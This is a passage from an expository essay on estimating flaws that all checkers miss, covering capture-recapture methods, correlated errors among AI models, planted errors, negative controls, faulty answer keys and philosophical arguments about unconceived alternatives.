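*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁).

It allows any two reviewers to be correlated. But it requires the first two to be as strongly correlated on the flaws that the third reviewer missed as on the flaws that the third reviewer found. (The measure of correlation is the odds ratio, which is the odds that the first reviewer finds a flaw when the second has found it, divided by the odds when the second has missed it.)

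This sounds weaker than independence, and so safer. On the four reports from the earlier table, three reviewers would get these results:

| Flaws in the report | Missed by all three | Chao's estimate | Estimate from no highest-order interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 with an 80% chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 obvious, 80 with a 50% chance | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 75 obvious, 125 with a 20% chance | 64 | 64 | 4,864 |
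| 125 with an 80% chance, 50 invisible | 51 | 1 | 1 |

The obvious flaws produce the figure of 4,864. They make the first two reviewers look strongly correlated on the flaws that the third found, and the formula assumes the same correlation on the flaws that the third missed, where there is none. Chao's estimate is exact for the reports without invisible flaws only because the non-obvious flaws are all equally hard to find. If their difficulty varied, the estimate would be too low. The invisible flaws have no effect on either estimate.

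*Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) compares this assumption with one that uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. For the report with 125 equally difficult flaws, the alternative would estimate that 28 were missed instead of 1. The paper concludes that users should know from the design of the data collection that their assumption holds. It also notes that the logarithmic formula is undefined unless every observable pattern occurs at least once. Ten reviewers can produce 1,023 such patterns, many more than the number of flaws in most reports.

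Das and Kennedy assume independence only among similar cases. For example, two hospitals' patient lists are not independent, because people go to the nearer hospital, but they might be independent among people who live in the same place. Estimating each kind of flaw separately also corrects the total in the example of the two specialist readers. One reader finds 80 statistical flaws, the other finds 20, and they have 16 in common, which gives 80 × 20/16 = 100, the correct number. The estimate for measurement flaws is also 100. But a kind of flaw that neither reader has ever reported would not have a category, so it would add nothing to the total.

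### Civilian casualties in the Kosovo war

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show what defending an assumption involves by estimating civilian casualties in Kosovo between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Four lists recorded 4,400 of these casualties. Three came from separate refugee interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the fourth came from exhumations for the war crimes tribunal.

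Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists were independent, because neither organisation had tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to the other, and they had interviewed people in similar areas. Under this assumption the estimate reduces to Lincoln–Petersen. The Bar Association recorded 1,528 casualties, Human Rights Watch recorded 685 and 108 appeared on both lists, so the estimated total is 1,528 × 685/108, or about 9,691, with a 95% interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The original 2002 study of these data had assumed no highest-order interaction among the four lists. When Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues applied that assumption, they got 16,941, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579.

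They then asked what would happen if the two lists were not quite independent. Human Rights Watch had chosen regions partly on the basis of reported abuses, so a casualty on its list may also have been more likely to appear on the Bar Association's. They expressed this dependence as a ratio, ξ, which is the odds that the Bar Association recorded a casualty that Human Rights Watch missed, divided by the odds that it recorded one that Human Rights Watch also recorded. If the lists are independent, ξ = 1.

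| ξ | Estimated casualties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| 0.9 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| 0.8 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| 0.7 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |

Reaching 16,941 would require a ξ of about 0.51, which they consider a large amount of dependence. Two earlier studies using other data had estimated 12,000 and 8,000, which gave some outside evidence that the results were about the right size.

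For the two reviewers, the same calculation puts the number of missed flaws at 5/ξ. Values of ξ from 0.7 to 1 give between 5 and 7 missed flaws. Getting the 55 that they actually missed requires a ξ of 0.09, which nobody would try without already suspecting a large blind spot. A sensitivity analysis gives an upper bound, but the bound is only as reliable as the evidence for the lowest value of ξ. In Kosovo, that evidence came from knowing how the interviewers had worked. For a shared blind spot, someone would need to know how strongly reviewers' chances of noticing a flaw are correlated, including for kinds of flaws that none of them has ever noticed.

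### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have compared overlap estimates with known totals, but Eick and colleagues had no true count when they first applied the method to inspections of software designs in the early 1990s. They instead asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. Inspectors who were all unaware of some kind of defect would presumably have given the same answer.

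*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used better data. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read eight versions of requirements documents for systems such as a cash machine and satellite ground software. Each version contained between 15 and 29 known defects and had six to eight readers. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six readers, calculated six kinds of estimate for each team and compared them with the true number of defects.

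The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the study's standard of a typical error within 20% and no wild outliers. The best method for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. Chao's estimates were closest to the truth on average but occasionally far too high, and the worst estimate from any three-person team was fifteen times the true number. An earlier report on the same data, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, put the typical error of the best models at 5% to 16% for four or more inspectors. Those models allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues recommend one called the jackknife, which extrapolates from how much the total drops when one inspector's list is left out.

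An error of 5% to 16% would be good enough for deciding whether to inspect a document again, which was the engineers' question. But the test could include only defects that somebody had found. The defects in the NASA documents were found in later stages of development, and the researchers put them back before the inspections. The results are therefore evidence that overlap can estimate how many defects a small team has missed, when further work would reveal them. They provide no information about defects that later work also missed. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that anyone who wants to use these methods in practice should first test them on naturally occurring defects. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, also found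 a need for more experience of real use.

Estimates that are reliably too low can be scaled up, but any such correction relies on past totals, which also omit defects that nobody ever found. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and add a correction based on experience. Briand and colleagues also tried to calibrate their estimates using the errors from other inspections, but found that this had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

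### Overlap between AI reviewers

AI reviewers make these methods easy to apply, since a model can review the same paper a hundred times. But a discovery curve from a hundred runs of one model levels off at what that model can find with that prompt. Using different models may not add much variety. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares language models with human experts at reading research on microbes and cancer. When asked about a study's limitations, the models tended to raise the same ones as each other, while the experts generally raised different, complementary ones.

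The study did not estimate how many limitations everyone had missed. A Lincoln–Petersen estimate of that number would tend to be low if it used two models' answers and high if it used two experts' answers, even though both pairs had read the same papers. The models' overlap may come partly from skill, because their answers often combined points that different experts had made, and two perfect reviewers would also produce identical lists. The amount of overlap therefore can't be used to distinguish skill from a shared habit of attention. Comparing the models' lists with the experts' can help, because any valid limitation that an expert raised and every model left out can't be detected from the models' overlap alone.

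## Experiments in which the right answer is known in advance

An experimenter who already knows the right answers can mark the checkers' work against an answer key, which can reveal flaws that all of them missed. Comparing the checkers' lists with one another cannot reveal such flaws. She can also plant errors in sound work and see who notices, or run a method on a question whose true answer she believes to be "no effect".

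### Separately written programs that failed together

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers of safety-critical systems proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the versions vote on each output. The plan relied on separate teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. They took the correct answers from another program, which had already passed extensive testing.

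Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They failed together on 1,255, including two cases on which eight versions failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990) that unrelated mistakes could also cause joint failures, because some unusual inputs exposed several kinds of faulty reasoning.

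Judging from the counts of joint failures, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would still fail about 19 times less often than a typical single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail about 600 times less often.

### How often AI models choose the same wrong answer

Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if models chose wrong options at random. On the second, they matched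 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. But one pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

It is less clear why accuracy has this effect. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that different models develop similar internal representations. The choice of questions probably contributes too. A more accurate model gets the ordinary questions right, so more of its remaining errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong option. Two people who had never met might both choose that option too, so random choice is a low baseline for comparison.

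Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Both leaderboards drew on the MMLU question set, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error. When two models both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key, the test counts a shared error, even if the models' actual mistakes are completely independent.

| True error rate of each model | How often their answers match when the key marks both wrong |
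|---|---|
| 40% | 37% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 10% | 78% |

If the answer key were perfect, every figure in the second column would be 33%. In the last row, both models answered correctly on most of the questions counted as joint errors. Errors in the key can't easily explain why models from one company match more often than equally accurate models from different companies. They could explain some of the link between accuracy and matching, but Kim and colleagues' figures don't show how much.

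In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote by putting 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions. If 15 such models had made independent errors, a majority of them would have been right on about 98%. The actual majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

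Every model failed the same five questions, which makes them natural candidates for a shared blind spot. Manrique and colleagues found different causes for these failures. One question depended on an administrative resolution that nobody had shown the models, another was ambiguous, and a third involved a disputed point of legal doctrine. In the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a concrete answer over such options. Only those last two look much like a blind spot in the models.

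*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions and finds that models from different companies also share errors.

| Claude model | Questions that it and GPT-4.1 both failed | Same wrong answer | Expected share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
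| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. On the shared errors, GPT-4.1 gave its usual answer in about 85% of repeated attempts, so asking it again would rarely have exposed the problem. All four models failed six of the 46 questions. On one of those, the answer key lists B but every model chose D, which could mean a shared misconception or a misprint.

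The same doubt applies to a larger count. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from four companies ten yes/no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. Each model answered 75% to 82% of the questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about five of the 3,000 questions, but all four were wrong on 172.

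Of these unanimous errors, 75 concerned religious use. In every case the models answered that a script was used for religion when the correct answer, according to the key, was that it was not. Fukui attributes this to the models' shared training text, in which descriptions of non-Western scripts emphasize religion. But he built the key with AI help, and he grants that another expert could reasonably mark Mongolian and Manchu as religious, since scribes used both to copy Buddhist scriptures. Excluding the questions about religion still leaves 97 unanimous errors.

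Some of those 97 are doubtful too. The key lists Arabic and hiragana as not using diacritics, although Arabic has optional vowel marks and hiragana uses small marks to distinguish *ga* from *ka*. It also lists Egyptian hieroglyphs as not written from right to left, although they usually were. Whether the models or the key is wrong depends on how one defines the feature. Fukui proposes that specialists in writing systems recode the answers without seeing the existing ones.

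These studies leave little doubt that models from different companies make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the answer key and the mix of questions, and because most of the models tested are now much weaker than the best ones.

### Questions that people find easy

People can sometimes see an error that every AI model makes, and two benchmarks published in November 2026 rely on this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without expert knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts.

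The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. With several attempts at each family of question variants, all five reached 100%. When they had to answer every variant correctly every time, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common mistakes were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

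In Kelly and colleagues' test, most of the best models' failures are slips rather than blind spots, and many would show up as disagreements between repeated attempts.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports failures that look more like blind spots. It contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each answered correctly by three people working separately. A model solved a question if at least one of its three attempts was right. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra to their results, there were 461 questions (16%) that no model they tested had solved.

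That 16% shows that a large group of AI models, from several companies, can all fail where three ordinary people succeed. Anyone relying only on those models would have had no correct answer to compare the wrong ones with. The figure does not estimate how often models all fail at tasks people find easy, because Su and colleagues had first removed the questions that were easy for models.

People have weaknesses too, and models can expose them. *FlowBench* (2026) tests the ability to tell where objects are relative to one another after something has moved. People answered 84% of questions correctly when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer. When the movement changed which object was nearer, they scored 54% on questions about this, and every error was the answer that had been correct before the movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points higher than people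 on questions about whether objects were within a given distance, although people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

Su and colleagues' rule would have removed many of the FlowBench questions on which people do worst. A benchmark that keeps only questions people get right can reveal blind spots in AI models but not in people. On 91% of the FlowBench questions that two people answered, at least one was right, so most human errors there were not shared by both people.

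### Planted errors

Marking answers right or wrong works when questions have definite answers. Reviewing research is open-ended, and nobody has a full list of what is wrong with a paper. An experimenter can get around this by starting with a paper she considers sound and adding errors to it.

Human reviewers do poorly on such tests. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who returned reports commented on an average of two of them.

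In an early test of an AI reviewer, *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert 713 errors, each undermining a main claim, into published papers. GPT-5, the best model they tested, located 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. Newer models may well do better, so these figures are more useful as examples of the method than as a guide to current ability.

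An editor can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the editor plants 20 errors in a long report, and reviewers find 16 of them along with 80 real errors. If the reviewers are equally good at finding both kinds, they have also found 80% of the real errors, so the report had about 100 real errors and about 20 remain. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate with the editor's list in place of the first reviewer's, and it too leaves out any real errors that no reviewer can see.

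Planting errors has an advantage over comparing reviewers, because the person who plants an error knows where it is without having to detect it. A researcher could swap two columns in a data file and write up the results, and she would know the paper was wrong even if nobody could tell by reading it. If a hundred reviewers then missed every such swap, she would have found a shared blind spot. She might also learn that showing reviewers the data file would fix the problem. This method can therefore reveal kinds of error that people know exist but no checker recognises.

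Experiments with planted errors cannot reveal a kind of error that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to choose what to plant. A physicist who has never thought of a particular disturbance cannot write a paper that deliberately ignores it. If an AI model invents the errors, as in the experiment by Xi and colleagues, they are limited to what the model can think of. If the reviewers are similar models, the planted errors may be the ones they would already think to check for.

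A computer could instead make random changes. Software engineers do this in *mutation testing*, which alters a program in many small ways and counts how many of the alterations the program's tests detect. Random changes may expose weaknesses that no tester had considered. But they only alter what is already in the program or paper, so if the original leaves out a disturbance that nobody knows about, every altered copy leaves it out too.

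Researchers can also test reviewers on papers with real errors that came to light later. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) uses 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the errors it reported were on the list. These errors are more realistic than invented ones because researchers made them by accident. But someone eventually caught all of them, as with the defects in the NASA inspections.

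### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a question to which researchers believe the true answer is "no effect". If a method shows an effect anyway, something is wrong with the method, and researchers can detect this without having anticipated the cause.

Earlier studies had found much lower death rates among older people who had been vaccinated against flu than among those who had not. In *Evidence of Bias in Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Seniors* (2006), Jackson and colleagues made the same comparison for the weeks before the flu season, when a flu vaccine could prevent hardly any deaths, so the true difference should have been close to zero. Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die in those weeks, a bigger difference than during the flu season itself, and the vaccine could not have caused it. Healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated, but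 the comparison would have exposed the bias even if nobody had thought of that explanation.

In *Interpreting Observational Studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a correction for drug-safety research. Such research often compares the medical records of people who did and did not take a drug, but the two groups can differ in ways that no researcher has recorded or considered. Schuemie and colleagues reproduced three published studies with different designs as closely as they could, then applied each design to a set of drugs that experts did not believe caused the harm in question.

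An unbiased method would find a statistically significant effect for about 5% of such drugs, by chance alone. These methods did so much more often. Schuemie and colleagues then used the false effects to recalibrate significance, in three steps:

1. For each negative control, take the logarithm of the estimated relative risk, which is zero if the drug appears to have no effect. The true value is assumed to be zero, so any departure comes from bias or chance.
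2. Chance accounts for a predictable amount of scatter, which each estimate's standard error describes. Fit a normal distribution to what is left. Its mean μ is the method's average bias, and its standard deviation σ measures how much the bias varies from drug to drug.
3. For the drug of real interest, with estimate *y* and standard error τ, replace the usual test statistic *y*/τ with (*y* − μ)/√(σ² + τ²).

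Suppose a study finds that a drug raises the risk of liver injury by 50%, so *y* = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. If τ = 0.15, the usual statistic is 2.7 and the p-value is 0.007. Now suppose the negative controls give μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25. The calibrated statistic is about 1.05, and the p-value rises to 0.29. An effect this large would not be unusual for a harmless drug studied in this way.

More patients would reduce τ but not σ. With unlimited data and the same estimate, the usual p-value would shrink towards zero, but the calibrated one would be 0.22. The controls here measure error that repetition cannot remove. When Schuemie and colleagues applied their correction to the published literature, they concluded that at least 54% of findings reported as significant were not.

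The correction assumes that the bias for the drug of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases for the controls. This assumption can fail if a source of bias affects only that drug. For example, doctors might prescribe a stomach medicine for pain that is really an early symptom of undiagnosed cancer. The medicine would then appear to cause cancer, but controls that doctors prescribe for unrelated complaints would not have the same bias.

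Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of Empirical Calibration of p-Values Using Observational Data*, tested what happens when the assumptions behind calibration fail. Mild violations made the calibrated test too cautious, but more extreme ones made it produce too many false positives. They also found that calibration could make real harms much harder to detect, which a drug regulator might reasonably worry about more than false alarms. They considered calibration premature for routine use.

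Still, negative controls can capture the effect of a disturbance that nobody has imagined, which planted errors cannot. If the disturbance affects the controls in the same way as the real question, it contributes to μ and σ, which then give a probabilistic ceiling on the bias. The evidence that it affects both in the same way has to come from knowing how similar the controls are to the real case.

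Good controls are hard to find because the right answer must be certain and the data must contain the same sources of bias as a real study. An AI system that analyses medical data could be given records in which a computer has shuffled the outcomes among patients. The experimenter would then be certain that any link the system reported between a drug and an outcome was false. But shuffling also removes the real differences between people who take a drug and people who don't, so this control could not detect the bias that Jackson and colleagues found. Using a real drug as the control preserves those differences, but researchers can be less sure that it is harmless. In psychology, critics came to use Daryl Bem's experiments on precognition as an accidental negative control for the field's usual methods.

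### When the answer key is wrong

Someone has to decide which answers are correct, which flaws were absent before any were planted, or which drugs are harmless. Whoever writes the answer key is therefore another checker, who may also have blind spots.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, shows how long a faulty answer key can stay in use. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for fairness. The answer key is a set of automatic tests, which a model's repair must pass to count as correct. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value. If several models had failed the same problem because its tests rejected correct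 solutions, their shared failure would have been evidence of a fault in the tests.

Answer keys taken from prize-winning work can also be wrong. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) takes its reference answers from prize-winning papers in a modelling competition. One paper gave 1.406276 metres per second as the best speed for a procession of dancers carrying a dragon. Recomputing the result showed that one of the dragon's handles would have to move at 2.2568 metres per second, which broke the rules of the problem, so the benchmark uses a corrected answer of 1.246266 metres per second.

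Most areas of Colombian law had a single expert evaluator. One question still reached the final collection with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models gave the listed answer.

Disagreement between the checkers and the answer key reveals errors like these. The table lists the four possibilities when all the checkers give the same answer.

| | Checkers give the true answer | Checkers give a wrong answer |
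|---|---|---|
| **Key is right** | The test counts a success | The test counts a shared error |
| **Key has the same wrong answer as the checkers, or would mark the truth wrong** | The test counts a shared error, and an audit may correct the key | The test counts a success |

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one because if the key contains the checkers' own mistake, their scores go up and nobody has a reason to look again. Audits usually start from failures. OpenAI examined problems that models kept failing, Manrique and colleagues examined the hardest questions, and the FlowBench team rechecked the questions that both human participants had missed. This approach is efficient at finding correct answers that the key rejects, but it is likely to miss wrong answers that the key accepts.

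Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using one AI model's answers as the key for judging others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was greater for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A new checker that lacked everyone's blind spot would lose marks in the same way, since the answers that only it got right would look like errors until someone investigated them.

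*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) verifies each answer in its key by two independent methods. Many of the wrong answers from middling models came from recognisable textbook shortcuts, and they would have counted as correct under a key that relied on the same shortcuts. A second method protects against this if it does not use the same shortcut.

Auditors could also recheck a random sample of the answers on which the key and all the checkers agree. They would find misprints and other slips that went unnoticed because nobody failed the question, but not mistakes that the auditors themselves were inclined to make.

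## What a long failure to find an error shows

When a result can't be checked against a known answer, people often trust it because able critics have spent years looking for a mistake and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the critics were to find a mistake if there was one. Their failure is strong evidence against a mistake they would almost certainly have found, but it is no evidence against one in a blind spot they all share, because they would have found nothing whether or not it existed.

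### Rivals that nobody has considered

Scientists often support a theory by *eliminative inference*. They list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one left. This works only if the list included the serious rivals. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that serious rivals were often missing, and he calls these *unconceived alternatives*. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised this worry earlier, asking whether anyone could dare to say that no other hypothesis was imaginable (quoted in Konstantinou's 2022 seminar notes, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*).

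*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main evidence, which comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused their offspring's features, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Galton assumed that every unit of heredity expresses itself automatically, and did not consider that its expression might depend on other units. Weismann did not conceive of specialised cells that each keep a full copy of the hereditary information. Biologists later accepted all three overlooked ideas, so they were serious rivals and not a sceptic's inventions. Stanford concludes that people should use today's fundamental theories without believing them to be literally true.

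One objection is that Stanford's cases concern three individuals over about 25 years, and other biologists soon supplied what they had missed. A larger community with more time might exhaust the serious possibilities. Stanford answers that the space of possible theories may have no clear limits, so there could always be more to find.

Ruhmkorff replies that even if the history shows that scientists are bad at thinking of rival theories, it doesn't show that there is usually a rival they have missed. The sample is also biased, because Stanford examines theories that scientists later replaced, nearly always with something that nobody had thought of at the start. Theories that scientists still accept might balance the sample, but nobody can confirm that any of them lacks an unconceived rival.

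The same distinction applies to a panel of reviewers. Evidence that they often miss a certain kind of flaw makes their clean report less reassuring, but it is not evidence that the work they reviewed has that kind of flaw.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The *catch-all hypothesis* is that every explanation proposed so far is false. Ruhmkorff shows how it limits eliminative inference in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. Suppose a scientist gives theory A a probability of 30%, theories B and C 20% each, and the catch-all the remaining 30%. If experiments rule out B and C, their 40% is split evenly between A and the catch-all, which started equal, so each rises to 50%. Elimination can't raise A any further because no other proposed theory is left to rule out. If Stanford is right that the best theory probably has an unconceived rival at least as plausible, the catch-all should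 start at least as high as that theory, and elimination can never raise the theory much above 50%.

Evidence against the catch-all itself would help but is hard to get. A specific theory predicts what an experiment should show. The catch-all covers many unspecified theories, which would predict different results, so nobody can calculate how probable a given result would be if the catch-all were true.

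Making the list logically complete does not solve the problem, because a complete list can still hide the possibilities that matter. Ruhmkorff gives the example of human origins. Modern humans must have evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both or in neither. But genetic data turned the question into how much various archaic populations had contributed to different groups of modern humans.

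For such reasons, many philosophers think that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a probability at all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disputes this. *Awareness growth* means coming to consider a possibility for the first time. In her example, somebody with a wrapped book thinks that it must be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. That person's awareness could grow in three ways:

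- They realise that the book could be a paperback or a hardback, which divides both existing possibilities.
- They realise that poems can be in verse or in prose, which divides one of them.
- They realise that the book could contain short stories, which is neither of the possibilities they had in mind.

Learning of a new possibility, known as awareness growth, causes trouble for the standard Bayesian model. A standard Bayesian reasoner spreads 100% of their belief over a fixed space of possibilities, and if they have only heard of novels and poems, short stories seem to have no place in it. Many philosophers therefore apply probabilities only to the possibilities that a person currently has in mind. De Canson keeps the fixed space and argues that the person already had a region for "neither a novel nor poems", which splits in two when they learn about short stories. On this view, awareness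 growth makes a person better able to tell possibilities apart, much as a new checker can separate items that Mahran's panel had confused.

On this view, reviewers can coherently give a probability to "this paper has a flaw of a kind that none of us has thought of". But the standard Bayesian rules only require that probabilities be consistent with each other and that people update them on evidence, so they do not determine whether the number should be 1% or 40%.

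Finding a new kind of flaw could lead reviewers to either lower or raise the probability they give the catch-all for unknown flaws. They could lower it by taking out the new flaw's share. Or they could treat the discovery as a sign that more unknown kinds of flaw exist and raise it, just as the Good–Turing estimate treats recent new finds as a guide to future ones.

Ruhmkorff thinks that evidence against unconceived rivals to a theory could accumulate over generations. The theory would have to remain stable despite vigorous efforts to replace it, and there would have to be reasons, such as funding for unpopular views, to think that a good rival would have surfaced. He compares today's scientists to masons who will not live to see their cathedral finished. He tentatively allows that, in the meantime, scientists may be more optimistic or more pessimistic about their best theories.

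### The no-alternatives argument

String theory is very hard to test by experiment, and some physicists trust it partly because nobody has found a good alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether such a failure can be evidence at all. Their model has four variables:

- *T* is the proposition that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
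- *F* is the proposition that scientists have not found an alternative despite a long and serious search.
- *Y* is the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- *D* is how difficult it is to find an alternative, which depends on the problem and on the searchers' ability and tools.

The argument depends on five assumptions. First, once someone knows the number of alternatives (*Y*), learning that the search failed (*F*) gives them no more information about whether the theory is adequate (*T*). Second, difficulty (*D*) and *Y* are independent. Third, more alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and more difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, more alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate. Fifth, for at least two possible values of *Y*, the larger makes both a failed search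 and an adequate theory strictly less likely than the smaller does.

It follows that P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*), so failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. To see why, let *y*ₖ be the probability that there are *k* alternatives, *t*ₖ the probability of *T* in that case, and *f*ₖ the probability of a failed search, averaged over the levels of difficulty. Then

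P(*T* and *F*) − P(*T*)P(*F*) = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ *y*ᵢ*y*ₖ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢ − *f*ₖ).

Neither *t* nor *f* increases as the number of alternatives grows, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The last assumption makes at least one term positive. Dawid and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many alternatives, provided nobody is already certain there are infinitely many.

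The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose a reader thinks a long proof is equally likely to be sound or to contain a serious flaw, and critics would miss such a flaw 10% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that the proof is sound rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%.

If there is also a 60% chance that all the critics are blind to this kind of flaw, the chance of missing an existing flaw becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The same failure then raises the probability that there is no flaw from 50% to only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64), or 61%. Further failed searches by similar critics barely raise it more.

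| Failed searches | Probability of soundness, no shared blindness | Probability of soundness, 60% chance of shared blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 61.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 62.5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 62.5% |

The failure also makes shared blindness more likely. After one failed search, its probability rises from 60% to 73%, a factor of 1.22. The probability that the proof is sound rises by the same factor, because a failed search is certain both if the proof is sound and if the critics are blind.

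Dawid and colleagues recognise that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory. Anyone using their argument in a real case would have to show that the failure favours the theory more, which they say is hard to prove in general.

### Objections to the argument

Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the theorem cannot guarantee more than negligible support. For example, if critics would miss an existing flaw 99.9% of the time, their failure to find one still satisfies the theorem but raises the probability of soundness from 50% to only 50.03%.

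In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014), Herzberg examines the assumption that *D* and *Y* are independent, and proves a more general theorem that does not need it. Some restriction is still necessary, because without one a failed search could count against the theory. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have one alternative or ten, and searchers find nothing 10% of the time when there is one but 50% of the time when there are ten, because those problems are much harder. A failed search then raises the probability of ten alternatives from 50% to 83%.

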